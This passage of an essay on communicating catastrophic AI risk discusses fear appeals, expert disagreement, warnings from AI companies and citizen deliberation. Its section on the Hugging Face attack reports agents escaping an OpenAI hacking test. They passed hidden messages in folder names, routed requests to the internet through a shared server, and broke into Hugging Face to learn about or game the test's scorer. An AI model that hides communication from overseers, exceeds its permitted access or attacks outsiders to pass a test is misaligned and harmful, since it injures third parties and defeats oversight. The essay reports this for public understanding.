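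Trippenbach's team wanted to know which messages would make people act, but their focus groups suggest that people can find a message compelling without acting on it. People cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI, yet they rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about job loss can therefore rank highly and still mostly lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

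Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals work better for things people do once than for things they have to keep doing. If that applies to politics, frightening people about AI might be better at getting them to sign a petition than at keeping them coming to meetings for years.

All the AI studies also predate the summer of 2026, when the news widely reported that AI agents had escaped their developers' control. A warning that once sounded like science fiction may now be easier to believe, though more people will have heard it before. Either change could alter the effects Roniger measured in 2023, so those numbers are a poor guide to how the same articles would affect readers today.

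### The missing measure of anger

None of these AI studies reports how angry a warning made people. Roniger's results cover fear and hope, and most of the others cover only concern or estimated risk. Researchers who study fear appeals have had little reason to ask about anger, because a leaflet about skin cancer seldom gives readers anyone to blame. Warnings about AI often do, because they describe a danger that particular companies are creating on purpose.

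These studies could miss some effects of anger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, angry Americans saw less risk than frightened ones but supported tougher policies. Similarly, a warning that made people angry with AI companies might greatly increase their support for strict laws while barely changing their estimate of the chance of extinction. In a survey such as the one at Harvard, that warning would look like a failure.

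The source of the warning probably matters too. When the head of an AI company says that the technology could kill everyone, listeners may become afraid of AI, angry with him for building it, or suspicious that he is advertising his product's power. An experimenter could test this by randomly attributing the same warning to a company, an independent scientist or a campaign group, asking participants separately about fear, anger and trust, and checking some weeks later whether they had acted. No one seems to have done this yet.

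## Which approach suits catastrophic AI risk

Researchers developed most theories of risk communication from work on chemicals, reactors and vaccines. Catastrophic AI risk differs from these in ways that limit what officials can truthfully tell people and what people can do in response.

| | Vaccines | Radon | Nuclear waste | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a record of how often harm occurs? | Yes, from millions of doses | Yes, from studies of lung cancer | For decades of storage, not for millennia | No, only of smaller incidents |
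| Do experts agree about the danger? | Mostly | Mostly, less so about low doses | Mostly | No |
| Can people protect themselves? | Yes | Yes, with a test and ventilation | Barely | Barely |
| Do those who gain also bear the risk? | Mostly | Nobody gains | Only in part | Yes, but so does everyone else |
| Is a mistake reversible? | The programme can stop, but an injury may last | Owners can fix a house, but doctors often can't cure the cancer | With difficulty | Not after extinction |

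Correcting public fear with information requires a reliable figure for the risk. Danish researchers could test the MMR vaccine by comparing autism rates among half a million children, but there is no such record from which to calculate the risk of human extinction from AI.

People publish figures for catastrophic risks anyway. In 2016 *The Atlantic* reported that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event, such as a nuclear war or an AI takeover, as in a car crash. According to Sandman, the magazine had relied on a report by the Global Priorities Project, a group that wants more precautions against such events. The group had taken a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. The review had only assumed that number to help work out how much weight to give future generations. The group apologised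 and the magazine corrected the article.

A record of smaller failures would help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. It wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. Researchers could use a log to see whether failures are becoming more common, but not to work out how often they end in catastrophe, since none has.

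Individuals cannot protect themselves from an AI catastrophe, which makes it harder to use fear productively, as Witte would expect. Sandman points out that any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, while many people think that nothing can prevent an AI takeover, or at least nothing they could do. A communicator who frightens people about AI therefore has to offer them something to do together, such as supporting a law.

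The people building AI would die with everyone else in an extinction, so they have more reason to be careful than a company that dumps waste in somebody else's town. But they would also keep much of the gain if things went well. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making its owners very rich. An owner may like those odds, but a farmer in Bolivia faces the same 1% risk for a much smaller reward, and nobody has asked her. Giving her a say in the decision might address her complaint in a way that a more accurate estimate of the risk would not.

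Mistaken reassurance is more dangerous when the possible harm is irreversible. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies a rule of safety engineering to AI: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people means one expected death, and so does a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing 8 billion. By this reasoning, almost any story about extinction deserves some attention, so the rule is more useful for justifying research into AI risk than for deciding how much to give up for safety. Mistaken alarm can also do harm. A government that delayed AI needlessly could change its mind, but some people might already have died waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to discover.

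### What the experts disagree about

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10 and 25 per cent. *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide by the campaign group ControlAI, collects this and similar remarks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks such risks are overstated and that people can manage them by building AI gradually and developing countermeasures as they go.

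In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast to look for the source of such disagreements. They used several language models to break the guests' statements into premises and conclusions. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs.

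The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile systems, as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence permanently safe to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

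Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and two people checked the models' output for only thirty speakers. But if the finding is right, a leaflet about how AI works today would resolve very little of the disagreement, because both sides already accept most of what it would contain. Getting the experts to talk may not resolve much either, since Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement.

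The finding also limits what engagement can do. A citizens' assembly can't settle by vote whether a superintelligence would be controllable, but it can say what chance of catastrophe people should accept in return for the benefits. LeCun and Yampolskiy have no special authority on that question.

### When the maker gives the warning

In most disputes over technology, some people warn about the product and others sell it. Schwarz and Faj, in *Communicating and Perceiving Risks of Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Technology*, describe AI in roughly those terms, with prominent people urging care while influential people in business and politics have an interest in promoting it. The leading AI companies now both warn about AI and sell it. ControlAI quotes Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying that the bad case is "lights out for all of us".

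A company's warning about a danger it creates is better evidence of that danger if the warning hurts its business. A chemical company that says its plant might explode will probably lose money, but an AI company that calls its model dangerously capable may attract customers who want a capable model.

The warnings also tend to support conclusions that suit the company issuing them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model with alarming abilities and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. In August, after its own agents had broken into another company, OpenAI said that other developers' models would soon be as capable. Both statements may well be true, but each also gives the company a reason to keep developing AI. OpenAI did add that it would hold back its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed to catch up.

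A company's motives can't show whether its warning is true. Outsiders need something they can check, and the break-in provided some.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

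OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got out. They had no direct access to the internet or to one another, but they could install software from a shared server. From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks left each other messages there, hidden in folder names. They also found a way to make the server send requests to the internet for them. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

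METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

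The case is strong evidence that capable agents can get past the limits their developers set and attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will want to hurt people. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the product safeguards would have detected the behaviour. But people who fear losing control of AI don't assume that it will be malicious. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that pursue goals nobody chose, and hundreds of agents attacking a company to pass an exam is a small example of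 that.

OpenAI's conduct was mixed. An agent left the first message on the shared server on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access later that month. The managers who dealt with a security incident on the same server on 5 July didn't know what the team had noticed. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

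Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days in its offices and study about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and how OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR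 also admits that, while editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

People who were already angry with OpenAI can find evidence here of warnings that never reached the right people, but no evidence of a cover-up. In this case, accurate information also gave people who already feared AI agents better grounds for their fear, which supporters of the deficit model seldom expect.

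### Correcting people to what?

The case for correction starts from the premise that extinction by AI is speculative. No AI system capable of causing it exists, and alarm about it could lead governments to block useful technology or neglect problems that people already have. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial and replies to it.

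Some corrections are easy to defend. According to OpenAI, the July agents did not steal its customer data, so it's worth correcting people who think they did. Fear of extinction is different because there is no agreed estimate of the risk. An official who tells a worried man that the chance is 1 in 100,000 is giving him one opinion, and the head of Anthropic has put it at 1 in 10 or higher. A speculative risk isn't necessarily an unlikely one, since people who lack good evidence for a high estimate may also lack it for a low one.

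In the Zurich experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms, so one supposed drawback of alarm also seems smaller than *Nature* warned.

### Asking the people who bear the risk

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, distinguishes disputes over technical facts, over trust in institutions, and over values. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for groups that work on existential risk, applies his scheme. Information can help in disputes over facts. Disputes over trust call for dialogue, and disputes over values also call for mediation and for decisions in which everyone affected is fairly represented.

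AI involves all of these disputes, so information alone will not be enough. Even if experts agreed that a system had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, they would have no right to accept that risk on behalf of a farmer in Bolivia.

People worry more about jobs than about extinction, so a citizens' assembly that chose its own agenda might hardly mention catastrophe. If the organisers insisted on the subject, they would be deciding in advance what the public's concerns should be, as Wynne accused officials of doing. They could reasonably put catastrophe on the agenda alongside jobs and let the members decide how much time to give each.

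Deliberation may also be too slow. Canada took fourteen years to choose a site for its nuclear waste, while Anthropic released a powerful model nine weeks after withholding a similar one. An assembly cannot keep up with individual products, but it could recommend standing rules, such as what evidence of safety a company must publish before it trains a more capable system.

Consent is even harder to obtain. Eurajoki's councillors could accept or refuse a nuclear waste repository because most of the risk fell on their own town. One country's legislature can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the rest of the world, and companies in other countries can ignore its refusal.

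### Raising the alarm

People won't demand protection from a danger they haven't noticed or don't take seriously. PauseAI thinks people may accept rationally that AI is dangerous without feeling the danger, partly because they have learned from fiction to expect a happy ending. Sandman thinks outrage drives people's estimates of a hazard. He says teaching them statistics does "shockingly little good", and that a campaigner who wants them to demand precautions has to upset them.

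Catastrophic risks tend to arouse more public concern than risks that kill people one at a time. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood within a decade. Both cause 50 expected deaths a year, but only the second is likely to provoke an outcry. Extinction might be too extreme to provoke the same reaction, though, because people tend to treat very unlikely disasters as impossible. They also resist believing that something is dangerous when it offers benefits they want, as AI does.

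Some people may fear the precautions more than the disaster. Sandman campaigned in the 1980s for a freeze on nuclear weapons and met people who accepted that the arms race could end in mass extinction but thought Soviet domination would be worse. An American who accepts the case against building superintelligence might similarly oppose a halt to US development if China might continue.

Sandman also describes a "seesaw". People who are torn about a risk tend to focus on its likelihood or its severity, whichever they aren't hearing about. If a campaigner says that AI could kill everyone, they reply that it's unlikely. Sandman would therefore have the campaigner stress how unlikely the disaster is and leave the audience to reply that it would still be awful. A campaigner who believes Amodei's figure can't honestly call the disaster unlikely. The advice also doesn't help with people who have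 already made up their minds.

The main objection to raising the alarm is that much of the public is already worried and doesn't know what to do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Sandman cites the conventional wisdom that it takes a generation to get people upset enough to act on a familiar risk, as it did with seat belts and smoke alarms. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years don't have that long. Anger without a lawful outlet may also turn to violence, as it already has in a few cases.

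### Candour and something to do

Sandman gives communicators one of three jobs, depending on how large the hazard is and how upset people are. A communicator who accepts Amodei's estimate should alarm people who are calm about AI and help frightened people bear their fear. One who agrees with LeCun should calm frightened people. Sandman himself counts an AI takeover among the disasters that people do too little to prevent, though he concedes that nobody can estimate how likely these disasters are. Because experts disagree about the hazard, communicators can't be sure which job to do.

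In 2018 Sandman added situations in which hazard or outrage is still low but likely to grow. When both are likely to grow, he calls the job "pre-crisis communication". This category describes AI better than his original three, because people who disagree about today's danger can agree that the systems are becoming more capable and the public more worried.

Crisis communication suits this situation because it doesn't require anyone to know the odds. A minister could say that the experts she has consulted put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 1 in 4, and that she doesn't know who is right. She could explain what the government will do in the meantime, such as requiring companies to report any AI agent that escapes, and how people can comment on the rules.

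Crisis communicators usually expect the emergency to end, but catastrophic AI risk could last for decades, and people can't stay on alert that long. Any tasks the public is given also have to be real. If a minister invites comments that no official will read, she is only keeping people busy, and they will be angrier when they find out. A company managing a crisis it caused also has an interest in controlling how bad the crisis looks.

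### One announcement, five ways

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their programs before attackers had similar tools. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that these abilities came from general improvements, not from special training in hacking. Other companies could therefore expect their own models to acquire them.

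Two weeks later Altman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of marketing through fear. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing the company to someone who has built a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was in fact offering its partners up to $100 million of free use, though after that they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put in and $125 per million they got out.

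Outsiders could check part of the announcement. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that programmers had already fixed, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. For many flaws that were still open to attack, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company had them in April. A match doesn't prove that a flaw was serious or that a machine found it.

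Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and promised to report on the project within 90 days. But the public had to take Anthropic's word that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws, and that the company was withholding it because it was dangerous.

Communicators with different approaches might have begun the announcement like this:

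| Approach | Possible opening |
|---|---|
| Correcting | Our model found flaws in software you use. If you install updates, you face little extra danger. |
| Engaging | Our model can break into many computers. Before deciding who may use it, we want to hear from hospitals, small software projects and other countries. |
| Calming outrage | We built this, and you didn't ask us to. Critics warned that it would happen. An independent body will decide who gets it. |
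| Arousing concern | A machine can now break into your bank, and other companies will soon have one. Ask your representative what the law says about that. |
| Crisis communication | We don't know how soon attackers will have this. Install updates today. We will report again on 1 May, even if we have no news. |

Anthropic's version came closest to arousing concern, but it was addressed to companies and governments instead of voters. Anthropic warned that the fallout "could be severe" and urged defenders to act now. It told software maintainers how to apply for access but did not tell ordinary users what to do, though it could have advised them in one sentence to install updates.

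Correcting public fear with information would have been hard to justify, because nobody knew how much extra danger there was. Engaging with that fear would have taken time while flaws stayed unfixed, so Anthropic would have needed to consult people about the rules for access before it had such a model. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Letting others choose the users from the start, as in the version of engagement meant to calm outrage, would have been expensive for the company. That expense would have made it the best answer to Altman, since a company that no longer decides who gets access has less to gain from frightening people.

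On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model usually answers instead. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards, and it was still withholding the abilities it had warned about, so the quick release need not mean that the April warning was exaggerated. The June claim about safeguards was also easier to check, because independent researchers could try to get past them.
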